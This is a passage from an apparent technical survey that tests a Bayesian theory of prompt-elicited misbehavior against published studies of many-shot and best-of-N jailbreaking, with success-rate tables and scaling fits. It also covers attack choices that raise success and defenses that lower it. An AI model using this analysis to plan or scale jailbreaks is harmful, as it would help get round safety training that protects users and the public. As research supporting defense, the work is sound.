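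When a persona fails a Bayesian test, then, the persona as the researchers defined it is not a component with the weight they gave it. For example, the unsteered model in the table answers in character 0.7% of the time without examples, and it needs 25 in-character answers in its prompt to reach even odds. If it were a mixture of a persona with a weight of 0.7% that always answers in character and a default that never does, a single in-character answer in the prompt would be enough to make it always answer in character.

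The same curve still defines a component. The chance that the model answers every question in character is the product of the chances for each answer, starting with 0.7% for the first and 1.8% for the second. If the curve continues in the same way beyond 128 examples, this product levels off at about e⁻⁶¹. By the earlier argument about runs, the texts that stay in character throughout form a component with that weight. The theorem's guarantee still applies, with log 1/α equal to 61 instead of 5. If the curve instead leveled off at 95%, the product would shrink to zero, and the component would have to be one that answers in character 95% of the time.

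Components don't have to come from the training data either. Suppose a forecaster has never seen a die that nearly always lands on six, and predicts rolls only by counting. After n rolls that include k sixes, it gives six a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 6). A mixture of all possible loaded dice, with equal prior density, makes exactly the same forecasts. Dice that land on six at least 90% of the time have a total prior weight of only 1 in 100,000 in that mixture, but after 44 sixes in a row the forecaster gives another six a 90% chance. In the same way, a chat model that only imitates its prompt could contain a hostile component even if no hostile source or character were represented separately in the model.

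Recognizing a persona in a model isn't enough to determine α and β. A developer who finds a "toxic persona" feature still doesn't know how rare the matching component is or how long a prompt it would take to bring it out, and removing the feature might leave other bad components in place.

The gap is especially clear for gibberish strings, found by computer search, that make open-weight models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string is evidence about the Assistant's character, and suggest that it exploits a flaw in how the model simulates the Assistant. The theorem does not distinguish between evidence about character and exploiting a flaw, because it depends only on the string's likelihood ratio.

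## Many-shot prompting as a test of the theorem

Many-shot prompting comes close to the procedure in Theorem 5. An attacker fills one prompt with many examples of a behavior the model normally avoids and checks whether the model continues the pattern. If the examples resemble text from an ill-behaved component, each one should shift weight toward that component, and the theory predicts how the success rate should rise with the number of examples.

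### Hundreds of bad examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic results. The researchers created fake conversations in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another. A model that had not been trained to refuse such requests wrote the answers, playing much the same role as the hostile stand-in for Llama 2. The researchers shuffled the examples, added a new request at the end and sent the whole conversation as a single prompt. The table gives the success rates for Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023.

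| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A classifier that was right about 98% of the time judged the answers, so the rates near 1% may just be its mistakes. The higher rates are far too large to be explained by such mistakes, and they were still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

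Other behaviors took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the bad answer almost every time after about 128. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, 128 examples worked 31% of the time on Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best other automated attack.

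The choice of examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but a mixture of every topic except deception did. This makes sense if the model contains several bad components. Discriminatory answers are likely both from a component that is only bigoted and from one that complies with any request, so they do little to distinguish the two. A mixture of answers about fraud, weapons and hate is unlikely to come from the bigoted component, so it is stronger evidence for the one that complies with any request.

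### The curve a mixture predicts

In the simplest mixture, P₋ always gives the bad answer that the attacker wants and P₊ never does. The chance of a bad answer is then the posterior weight of P₋. If each of n examples adds β nats of evidence and α is small, the negative log-likelihood of the bad answer is

log(1 + e^(log 1/α − βn)).

Wolf and colleagues used the same expression as an upper bound on the divergence between Llama 2 and their stand-in.

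Anil and colleagues found a different curve, a power law:

C · n^(−λ) + K.

C (the intercept) sets the height of the curve, λ (the slope) sets how steeply it falls when both axes are logarithmic, and K is a floor. The formula is infinite at n = 0, so "Many-shot Jailbreaking" also tries a version that replaces n with 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ is another fitted constant. The table compares this version (λ = 0.5, n₀ = 1 and K = 0) with a two-component mixture that has log 1/α = 20 and β = 1. Both start at 20 nats.

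| Examples | Mixture (nats) | Power law (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 0.000000002 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.63 |

After ten examples, the bad answer is about 50 times as likely under the power law as in the mixture. After 40, the mixture gives it almost every time, but its probability under the power law is still only 4%. The change comes late and suddenly in the mixture, whereas under the power law it starts early and keeps slowing down.

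The success rates for Claude 2.0 don't fit a single two-component mixture either. In such a mixture, the log-odds of a bad answer rise by the same amount with every example. For requests about deception, the log-odds rose by 0.080 nats per example between 16 and 32 examples, by 0.030 between 32 and 64, and by only about 0.01 after that. The third column below shows what would have happened if the first rate had continued.

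| Examples | Observed success | One mixture for all requests | A tipping point for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 18.4% | 20% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 75% | 40% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 99.8% | 60% |
| 205 | 72.7% | practically 100% | 74% |

### Can a mixture produce the slower curve?

The mix of blatant and subtle examples doesn't explain the gap, because if the attacker shuffles them, the total evidence still grows on average in proportion to their number.

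Differences between requests could explain it. The last column of the table gives the rates expected if Claude 2.0 switches abruptly from refusing to complying on each request, with the switching points spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 16 to 512 examples. These rates are close to the observed ones, even though each request follows the sudden curve of a two-component mixture. Researchers could check this explanation by sampling many answers to the same request at each prompt length and seeing whether the success rate for that request jumps.

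Many components could produce a power law too. The forecaster in the earlier dice example, which predicts another six with probability (k + 1)/(n + 6) after k sixes in n rolls, is an exact mixture of all possible loaded dice. If every roll so far was a six, the negative log-likelihood of another six is log((n + 6)/(n + 1)), which is 0.115 nats after 40 rolls and 0.012 after 400. Ten times as many rolls reduce it to about a tenth, so this is a power law with an exponent of about 1.

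A smaller exponent requires components that get rare quickly as they get closer to the behavior in the examples. Suppose that for every ε there is a component that falls short of a perfect forecast by ε nats per answer and has log 1/α = 25/ε. Halving the shortfall then doubles log 1/α. Over n answers, the model's total shortfall is at most 25/ε + εn for every ε. This bound is lowest at ε = 5/√n, where it equals 10√n. If the model stays close to the bound, its shortfall on the next answer is about 5/√n, a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

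The power law can rule out a component that predicts the examples perfectly. By the log 1/α bound derived earlier, the model's total shortfall on text from a component can't exceed log 1/α on average. Under a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, that total grows without limit. For the power law in the first comparison, it is 225 nats after 40 answers and over 1,200 after 1,000. The two-component curve with β = 1 also exceeds the bound, since its values add up to about 210 nats and log 1/α is only 20. An exact mixture can therefore follow that curve only if the final answer is much stronger evidence than each example, as when mildly rude examples precede a request for something dangerous. In the standard many-shot test, however, the final request and answer come from the same collection as the examples.

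Anil and colleagues also show how a power law could arise without any components. In their simplified transformer, one attention head (a part of the network that combines information from different positions) averages a vector from each example. The average gets less noisy as examples accumulate, and after n examples the expected success rate differs from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/n. They found power laws on harmless tasks too, such as trivia and commonsense questions, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. This finding doesn't show whether that ability works by reweighting components.

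### A Bayesian curve

Arora and colleagues derived a curve from Bayes' rule and compared it with the power law. Let ρ be the prior weight of the task that the examples demonstrate, a the probability that this task gives to each example, and b the probability that the alternative gives it. The predicted probability of another such example after n of them is

[ρ · a^(kn+1) + (1 − ρ) · b^(kn+1)] / [ρ · a^(kn) + (1 − ρ) · b^(kn)].

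The formula averages a and b, weighted by how plausible each source is after n examples. The constant k measures how much the model learns from an example. With k = 1, the formula describes an exact mixture of two sources and treats all examples as identical.

In the earlier example of a blatant persona, the chances of a hostile sentence were a = 0.9 and b = 0.001. If the persona starts with a weight of ρ = 1% and k = 1, a single example adds 6.8 nats and raises that weight to 90%. If k = 0.1, each example adds only 0.68 nats, and the two sources become equally likely after about seven examples. Real models can need dozens of examples of an answer they would almost never give unprompted, and a small k lets the formula match that. But a model with k below 1 updates more slowly than the exact mixture of those two sources would.

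They first tried the curve on the small models described earlier, whose training text came from five artificial sources. When fitted to all the data, the Bayesian curve and the power law had similar errors, 0.028 and 0.027 as a fraction of the average probability. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the error was 0.049 for the Bayesian curve and 0.062 for the power law. This advantage is modest, and the setting favors the Bayesian curve because the training data really was a mixture.

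They then tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's advantage over the Bayesian one was. The behavior of real models is therefore compatible with a mixture, but these experiments give little reason to prefer that explanation.

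### What alignment training changes

If training only lowers the prior weight of a bad behavior, Theorem 1 implies that an attacker can make up for it with a somewhat longer prompt. Arora and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior of harmful behaviors but not what they call "learnability", the rest of the formula, which covers what the model knows about the behavior and how fast it picks it up. With enough examples, the posterior weight still came close to 100%. In the example with k = 0.1, making the persona 100 times rarer would delay the tipping point by about seven examples and leave the curve just as steep.

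Anil and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using the power law. Ordinary alignment training, supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised C but did not reduce λ. They then trained models to give harmless answers after prompts with up to ten bad examples, and tested them with up to 30. This training also raised C but hardly changed λ.

The two descriptions differ in how much such training helps. In the Bayesian curve, a lower prior adds a fixed number to the examples the attacker needs, while in the power law, a higher C multiplies that number. With λ = 0.5 and K = 0, doubling C makes the attacker need four times as many examples to make the bad answer as likely as before. This increase may be enough to protect a model with a short context, though Anil and colleagues point out that combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak lowers C again.

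λ is hard to interpret as the speed at which a model becomes willing to misbehave, because the likelihood of a long answer depends on its exact wording as well as on whether the model complies. For insults, the negative log-likelihoods were around 100 nats, even at prompt lengths where Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time. Reluctance accounts for less than 1 nat of that, and nearly all the rest comes from the choice of words. The slope may therefore reflect how quickly the model picks up the style of the examples, and there is no particular reason to expect safety training to change that. The yes-or-no personality questions avoid this problem.

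Later work did flatten the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. Half of the attacks used made-up labels in place of the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker may invent such labels if a service strips the real markers from what a user types.

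After 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, two AI judges rated 3–4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 97–100% of the fine-tuned model's. On three sets of harmful requests, the share of appropriate answers rose from 54–79% to 96–99%. The fine-tuned model learned a new task from examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, the judges rated its replies in long ordinary conversations slightly worse.

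Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better than Anil and colleagues' because of the made-up labels. But their prompts were short, at most 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful requests, the slope was flatter but not zero, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin to succeed on that set at around 256 examples.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because this training makes bad behavior less persistent. A component that always misbehaves can have positive weight only if the chance of another bad answer approaches 100% as a run of bad answers gets longer. Training a model to recover after such runs keeps that chance down. Most safety training lowers the chance of the first bad answer but not the chance that more will follow. But the recovery training has to work at every length and in every format an attacker might use, and the experiments covered only some of them.

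### Text after the attack

A developer can also add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals in front of a many-shot attack with 205 examples, which reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%. The refusals lowered the log-odds of success by 0.29 nats, or 0.014 per refusal. For deception, one more harmful example at that length raised the log-odds by about as much as one refusal lowered them here. A warning placed before and after the examples cut the success rate to 2%.

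Even that is worth only 4.3 nats. After 205 examples the odds on a harmful answer were 1.6 to 1, so it didn't take much evidence to reverse them. The warning's success is therefore compatible with a mixture, and a longer attack might overcome the warning. An attacker who gains 0.01 nats per example would need over 400 more examples to make up the 4.3 nats.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) also proposes adding text at the end, one fixed example of safe behavior, but for a different reason. The paper treats a many-shot prompt as something like temporary fine-tuning, in which each harmful example pushes the model's internal state further from the region associated with refusal, and the safe example pushes it back. This account doesn't need separate personas. Like the single-trait reading of the persona experiments, it is hard to tell apart from BEB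 by behavior alone.

### Long prompts without bad examples

Some long prompts weaken refusals even though they contain no bad behavior to imitate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and then made one of 50 clearly harmful requests. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. With the total length fixed, the number of harmful examples (128, 512 or 2,048) made little difference. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones. Meaningless filler text also weakened refusals, as did a single harmless example repeated many times.

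The success rates didn't rise steadily either. They typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt got longer, and rose again near the maximum length. Neither a power law nor a two-component mixture has this shape.

Each of these prompts began with an instruction to take on a malicious role, so they were not harmless as a whole. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was nearly as long as they could handle. The filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to the instruction instead of supplying evidence of its own.

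Under BEB, harmless text can also be evidence for P₋. Suppose a well-behaved assistant wrongly refuses 1% of ordinary questions and P₋ never refuses anything. Each ordinary answer gives 0.01 nats of evidence for P₋, and 512 of them give about 5. But this can't explain the effect of meaningless text. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B behaved more like a mixture, since harmful examples brought out harmful answers and harmless ones did not. Instruction tuning reversed the pattern. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers had reported training it against many-shot attacks, which may be why it resisted the harmful examples better than the harmless ones.

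Other studies also find that length alone can matter, though it does not always weaken refusals. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models gave fewer safe answers as the surrounding text got longer, while for other models the text's relevance to the harmful request seemed to matter more. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of AI agents, found that refusal rates changed unpredictably with length and rose in some models. Its researchers suspect that some of the extra refusals were unrelated to safety.

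One likely cause is dilution. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers, models that flag unsafe text. As the text grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe cases they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while their accuracy on safe text barely changed. Repeating the unsafe passage throughout the text prevented much of the loss. A chat model might similarly overlook a harmful request that makes up a tiny part of the prompt. In a prompt full of harmful examples, the harmful content is not diluted, so a classifier should catch it more easily.

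### Newer models and longer reasoning

Claude 2.0, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well a current model would resist. It isn't clear that greater general ability makes a model more resistant. Among models in the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones needed fewer examples and had larger values of λ. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, compares this result with studies of other jailbreaks, some of which found that larger models were harder to attack and others that size made no difference.

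Newer models also often reason at length before they answer. The model writes this reasoning itself, and in an exact mixture, text that the model writes leaves the weight of P₋ unchanged on average, as the earlier discussion of the Waluigi effect showed. BEB therefore predicts that a prompt that has moved most of the weight to a persistent component will still succeed most of the time after any amount of reasoning. If reasoning lets a model recover from a many-shot prompt, the prompt had not moved most of the weight to a persistent component.

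*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests a related ability in 15 frontier models. It scatters fragments of a harmful request through up to 64,000 tokens and ends with a neutral question, so a model must combine the fragments to recognize the request. A model could fail because it didn't recognize the request, or because it did and still helped. Neither failure requires a shift toward a bad component, so a direct test of the prediction would have to give many-shot prompts to the same model with and without reasoning.

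### Which parts of the theorem hold up

There is good evidence that examples of a bad behavior can bring it out in a model that otherwise almost never shows it. Many-shot prompts did this in models from four developers, for behaviors ranging from insults to help with crimes. The examples came from other models or existing datasets, so an attacker doesn't need access to P₋. But researchers scored only the next answer, as Wolf and colleagues did, so the persistence that Definition 5 requires remains untested.

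The claim that rarity adds only logarithmically to prompt length has weaker support. Its best test so far comes from the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues. In their formula, the number of examples needed to reach even odds grows as a power of the initial deficit in nats. If that power is 2, a persona 148 times rarer, with a deficit of 10 nats instead of 5, takes four times as many examples. This is more than the doubling that Theorem 1 would suggest, but still a very small increase for such a large change in rarity. The formula predicted the tipping points well at different steering strengths.

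Harmful requests may be different. Between 16 and 205 examples, Claude 2.0's odds of helping with deception grew roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of examples. If each request followed that curve, a behavior 1,000 times rarer would take about 100 times as many examples. Fading evidence can cause this kind of growth. If each request instead has its own tipping point, the number of examples needed could still grow logarithmically with the behavior's rarity. We can't tell from the published averages which is true.

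The theorem also implies that ten times the precision requires only 2.3/β more sentences. If the power law continues, it requires far more. With λ = 0.5, reducing the remaining shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which guarantees only that some short prompt exists, not that shuffled examples from a dataset will form one. But an attacker who relies on such examples can expect a model to keep refusing some of the time long after it has begun to comply.

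## Best-of-N jailbreaking: repeated tries are a different matter

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends many short prompts, each a random variation of the same request, and stops when one answer breaks the rules. (In best-of-n selection, discussed earlier, the defender draws several answers.) A many-shot attack instead puts all of its evidence into one long prompt. Best-of-N jailbreaking has had high success rates, but these mostly show that bad answers have a probability above zero. They are weak support for Theorem 1, under which some prompt makes bad behavior the norm.

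### Ten thousand tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on eight text models and defended systems, all since superseded. The researchers made small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving each request readable. A classifier judged the answers, and the researchers checked every flagged answer by hand. An answer counted as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

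With up to 10,000 variations per request, the attack worked on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave a harmful answer to only 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unchanged. The attack's success rate on Claude was 41% after 100 variations and 68% after 500, so most of the gain came early.

For most models, the success rate averaged over requests followed a power law,

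−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of tries and a and b are fitted constants. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

### What a try is worth

If the earlier model that ignores its context gives a bad answer once in 10,000 tries on average, an attacker who makes 50,000 tries has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one. The model is then broken by the standard of best-of-N jailbreaking, even though no prompt makes its next answer any more likely to be bad.

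Tries don't add up as evidence because each one starts a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier ones. In a mixture, the attacker can also make each try more likely to succeed by adding evidence to the prompt. The table gives the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one bad answer. The mixture is the running example, with α = e⁻²⁰ and 5 nats per hostile sentence. For simplicity, the table assumes that P₋ always gives a bad answer and P₊ never does.

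| Hostile sentences in each prompt | Tries needed, mixture | Tries needed, context-ignoring model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 billion | 30,000 |
| 1 | 9.8 million | 30,000 |
| 2 | 66,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 447 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 30,000 |

Without hostile sentences, the mixture is much harder to break than the other model. After five, the mixture gives a bad answer almost every time, while the other model hasn't changed. Each hostile sentence divides the number of tries needed to break the mixture by about 148, until only a few are needed, so N tries have roughly the same effect as log N nats of evidence.

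Making a bad answer rarer therefore protects a model much better against repeated tries than against a well-chosen prompt. If training makes the answer 1,000 times rarer, an attacker who relies on luck needs 1,000 times as many tries. An attacker with a suitable prompt needs only 6.9 more nats, which in this example means lengthening the prompt by about one and a half sentences. A company can also notice thousands of near-identical requests from one customer, whereas the prompt in Theorem 1 has to work only once.

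### Where the power law comes from

If one request has a fixed chance p of success on each try, the chance that N independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. With p = 50%, ten tries all fail about once in 1,000 times. So it is odd that the average over many requests follows a power law, which shrinks far more slowly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by differences between requests. Suppose that p varies from request to request and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average chance that all N tries fail is then

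∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1).

After 100 tries, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded, and most of the remaining ones have a success rate of about 1% or lower per try. After 1,000 tries, most of the remaining ones have a rate of about 0.1% or lower. The chance that a given request has failed on every try shrinks exponentially, but the requests with the lowest success rates make up a growing share of the average.

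The third column of the table shows this case. In the last column, p is spread evenly between 1% and 100%, which leaves out the hardest requests and changes the average to 0.99^N/(N + 1).

| Tries | All fail, one request with p = 50% | All fail, p from 0 to 100% | All fail, p from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.99% | 0.36% |
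| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.10% | 0.000004% |

The last two columns differ little at first but greatly by 1,000 tries, because every request in the last column has a success rate of at least 1% per try. The long-run curve depends almost entirely on how many requests have success rates near zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), average failures shrink like N^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse holds too. Evenly spread rates correspond to b = 1. With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve the failures, because many more requests are close to impossible. (Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(success rate) instead of the failure rate, but the two are nearly equal when most requests have succeeded.)

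The data from the original experiments fit this explanation. On each request separately, failures fell exponentially. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law because its average failures fell faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explained that every request to it succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average down. Hughes and colleagues had found that much the same requests were hard for most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so difficulty seems to depend a good deal on the request itself.

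The same power law appears when language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where success means a correct answer. It results from averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty and has no special connection with alignment. A model that no additional text could influence, but whose error rate depended on the topic of the request, could produce exactly the same curve. We therefore can't infer from the curve whether the model contains an ill-behaved component.

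Averaging over requests may also explain the many-shot curves, but their horizontal axis is the amount of evidence in one prompt, not the number of separate draws.

### Is the exponent constant?

Three papers from 2026 disagree about the shape of the average curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here u and v. They proved that the share of requests still failing after N tries then approaches

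(Γ(u + v)/Γ(v)) · N^(−u),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law with a constant exponent, u. Evenly spread rates are the case u = v = 1, which gives 1/N, close to the exact 1/(N + 1).

The formula is useful for forecasting. If 40% of requests are still failing after 100 tries and u is 0.3, about 20% should still be failing after 1,000. Feng and colleagues tested such forecasts with three attack methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, although the true success rate might easily be one in 500.

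They also found that one attack can succeed less often than another on the first try but more often by the fifteenth. A safety test with only one try per question may therefore rank attacks in the wrong order.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that results from single tries can be misleading about defenses too. When Gemma 2 9B checked each request itself, it stopped 99.8% of individual tries, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But with 100 tries per request, attacks got past Gemma's own check on 12 of 100 requests and past the classifier on 10.

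Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the power law can give way to much faster, exponential progress. They compared plain requests with requests to which an attacker had added text designed to weaken refusals. With no such text, or only a weak one, failures shrank as a power law. With a strong one, they shrank roughly as

C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN),

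where C, ν and μ are constants for a given model and attack. The exponential factor appears when even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of a bad answer. In the last column of the table above, this minimum is 1%, and μ is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* gives similar trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But the strength of the model mattered as well as that of the attack: added text produced a clear departure from the power law in Llama 3.2 3B, while the curve for GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one.

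This is the part of the dispute that bears on Theorem 1, because here a change in the prompt raises the success rate of every try. Suppose a prompt gives P₋ the same weight w₋ for every request, and P₋ always complies. Each try then fails with probability 1 − w₋, so μ = −log(1 − w₋). In the running example, μ is 0.007 after three hostile sentences, 0.69 after four and 5.0 after five. By Theorem 1, a prompt can make μ arbitrarily large in such a mixture.

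Halder and colleagues explain their results with a theoretical model in which the added text shifts probability toward clusters of unsafe answers, and longer text shifts it further. The model resembles BEB, but its clusters contain single answers to one request, and it doesn't require the bad behavior to continue in later answers, as BEB does for a persistent component.

### Biroli's drifting exponent

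In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli argued that there is no constant exponent and offered another explanation for the exponential stage. The experiments tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public collection, for the two instruction-tuned Qwen models and 100 for each of the others.

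For the two main Qwen models, Biroli made 100 variations of each request and drew 300 answers to each variation. A separate run used 10,000 variations with one answer each. Biroli made most variations by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the input text inside the model, which requires access to its internals. A smaller test with changed spelling showed the same general pattern.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000, whereas under an exact power law it would stay constant. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. Biroli explains the rise by assuming that the logarithm of the success rate follows a bell curve across requests. Nearly impossible requests are then rarer than in a Beta distribution, so progress slows less as the number of tries grows.

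Biroli fitted this model to results from up to 100 variations and used it to predict the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for the Beta distribution. The choice between them matters less over shorter ranges. For the smaller Qwen model, the two predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 variations.

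Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the limited number of test requests. Once the attack has succeeded on all but the hardest request, the chance that every try on that one has failed shrinks exponentially, as it does for any single request. To check this, Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential stage began later for larger subsets, as expected if the limited number of requests causes it.

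The last column of the table fits either explanation. The 1% minimum could come from added text that weakens every refusal, or from a collection whose hardest request happens to succeed 1% of the time. Testing more requests would help distinguish the two, because it should delay the exponential stage only in the second case. But Biroli's experiments didn't include the strong added text that Halder and colleagues used, so each explanation could be right for its own experiment.

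The minimum can also come from the judge's errors. Biroli checked 500 answers by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one. On the 20 hardest requests, nearly all the main judge's flags were false alarms, and it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, a safe model would appear to fail at least once in 100 tries 76% of the time. The hand checks by Hughes and colleagues were important because even a small error rate in the judge can greatly distort the result over many tries.

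### Lucky draws or better prompts?

To connect best-of-N jailbreaking with the theorem, we need to know why a successful variation worked. The success may have been luck, in which case the same prompt would probably fail if sent again. Or the variation may have raised the chance of a bad answer, in which case it would continue to succeed more often than the others.

Suppose that for one model, every variation of a request works 1% of the time. For another, one variation in 50 works half the time and the rest never work. Counting successes over many variations can't distinguish these two cases, because both average a 1% success rate.

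| Test | Every variation works 1% of the time | One in 50 works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One variation, one answer | 1% | 1% |
| 100 variations, one answer each | 63% | 63% |
| One random variation, 100 answers | 63% | 2% |
| A successful variation, sent again | 1% | 50% |

Both models have the same best-of-N curve. Only the last two tests, which draw more than one answer to the same variation, distinguish them.

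In one test, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times without changing it. Varying the request produced 3.5 times as many successes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 times as many for GPT-4o. If the models ignored their context, the success rate would have been the same either way, so the wording matters.

Hughes and colleagues also resent successful variations 100 times each. These worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They concluded that the attack exploits randomness in the system instead of finding reliable prompts. That is fair for an attacker who wants a prompt that always works, but 46% is still much higher than the 0.6% for unchanged requests. Part of the difference is due to selection, since the average covers only requests that had succeeded at least once, and some of those may have been easy to jailbreak in any wording.

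Biroli's grid addresses this problem because it has 300 answers to each of 100 variations of the same request. The success rate depended on the variation. In the smaller Qwen model, a simple linear readout of the internal state at the end of the request, before the model had written anything, explained about two-thirds of the differences in success rate between variations of one request.

Biroli then changed the random noise slightly in the direction that the readout associated with success. On a selection of 30 requests, this raised the rate of flagged answers from 5.6% to 38%. A change of the same size in a random direction left it at about 6%. So some variations raise the success rate durably, not just by luck. Under the stricter judge, the rate also rose, but much less, from 0.7% to 1.8%.

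This is still far below the rate the theorem needs, which is close to 100% when P₋ always misbehaves. In Biroli's model, each request has a ceiling on its success rate that no random variation can exceed. For a typical request to the smaller Qwen model, the ceiling is about 16%. If it held for every possible prompt, it would protect the model from Theorem 1, as the earlier cap on the posterior weight would. But the ceiling comes from random variations, and the deliberately chosen ones averaged 38% on their 30 requests. Someone who selects text as evidence for bad behavior may reach an even higher rate.

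Hughes and colleagues came close to testing this when they combined best-of-N jailbreaking with a many-shot prompt. On its own, a prompt with 100 harmful examples worked on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining it with random variations cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

If N tries are equivalent to log N nats, the examples reduced the tries needed by the equivalent of log(6,000/274) = 3.1 nats. The rise from 0.6% to 6.3% is a gain of 2.4 nats in log-odds. The two figures are reasonably close, given that both come from averages over very different requests. Evidence and tries should trade off this way in a mixture, but any other account in which examples make each try more likely to succeed would predict much the same.

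As with many-shot prompts, a stronger test would sample many answers to the same request at each prompt length. It would also have to let the conversation continue after a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first harmful answer, and Biroli cut every answer off after 96 tokens, so neither experiment can show whether a model that has misbehaved once keeps misbehaving.

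## What would escape the theorem: removal, short prompts and steering

Theorem 1 does not guarantee that an attack will succeed if the bad component has no weight, if users can't enter a long enough prompt, or if the developer alters the model's internal activations while it answers. The distribution the theorem describes also excludes text filters that run outside the model, which *Position* (2026) classes as system-based control.

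### How close to zero is close enough?

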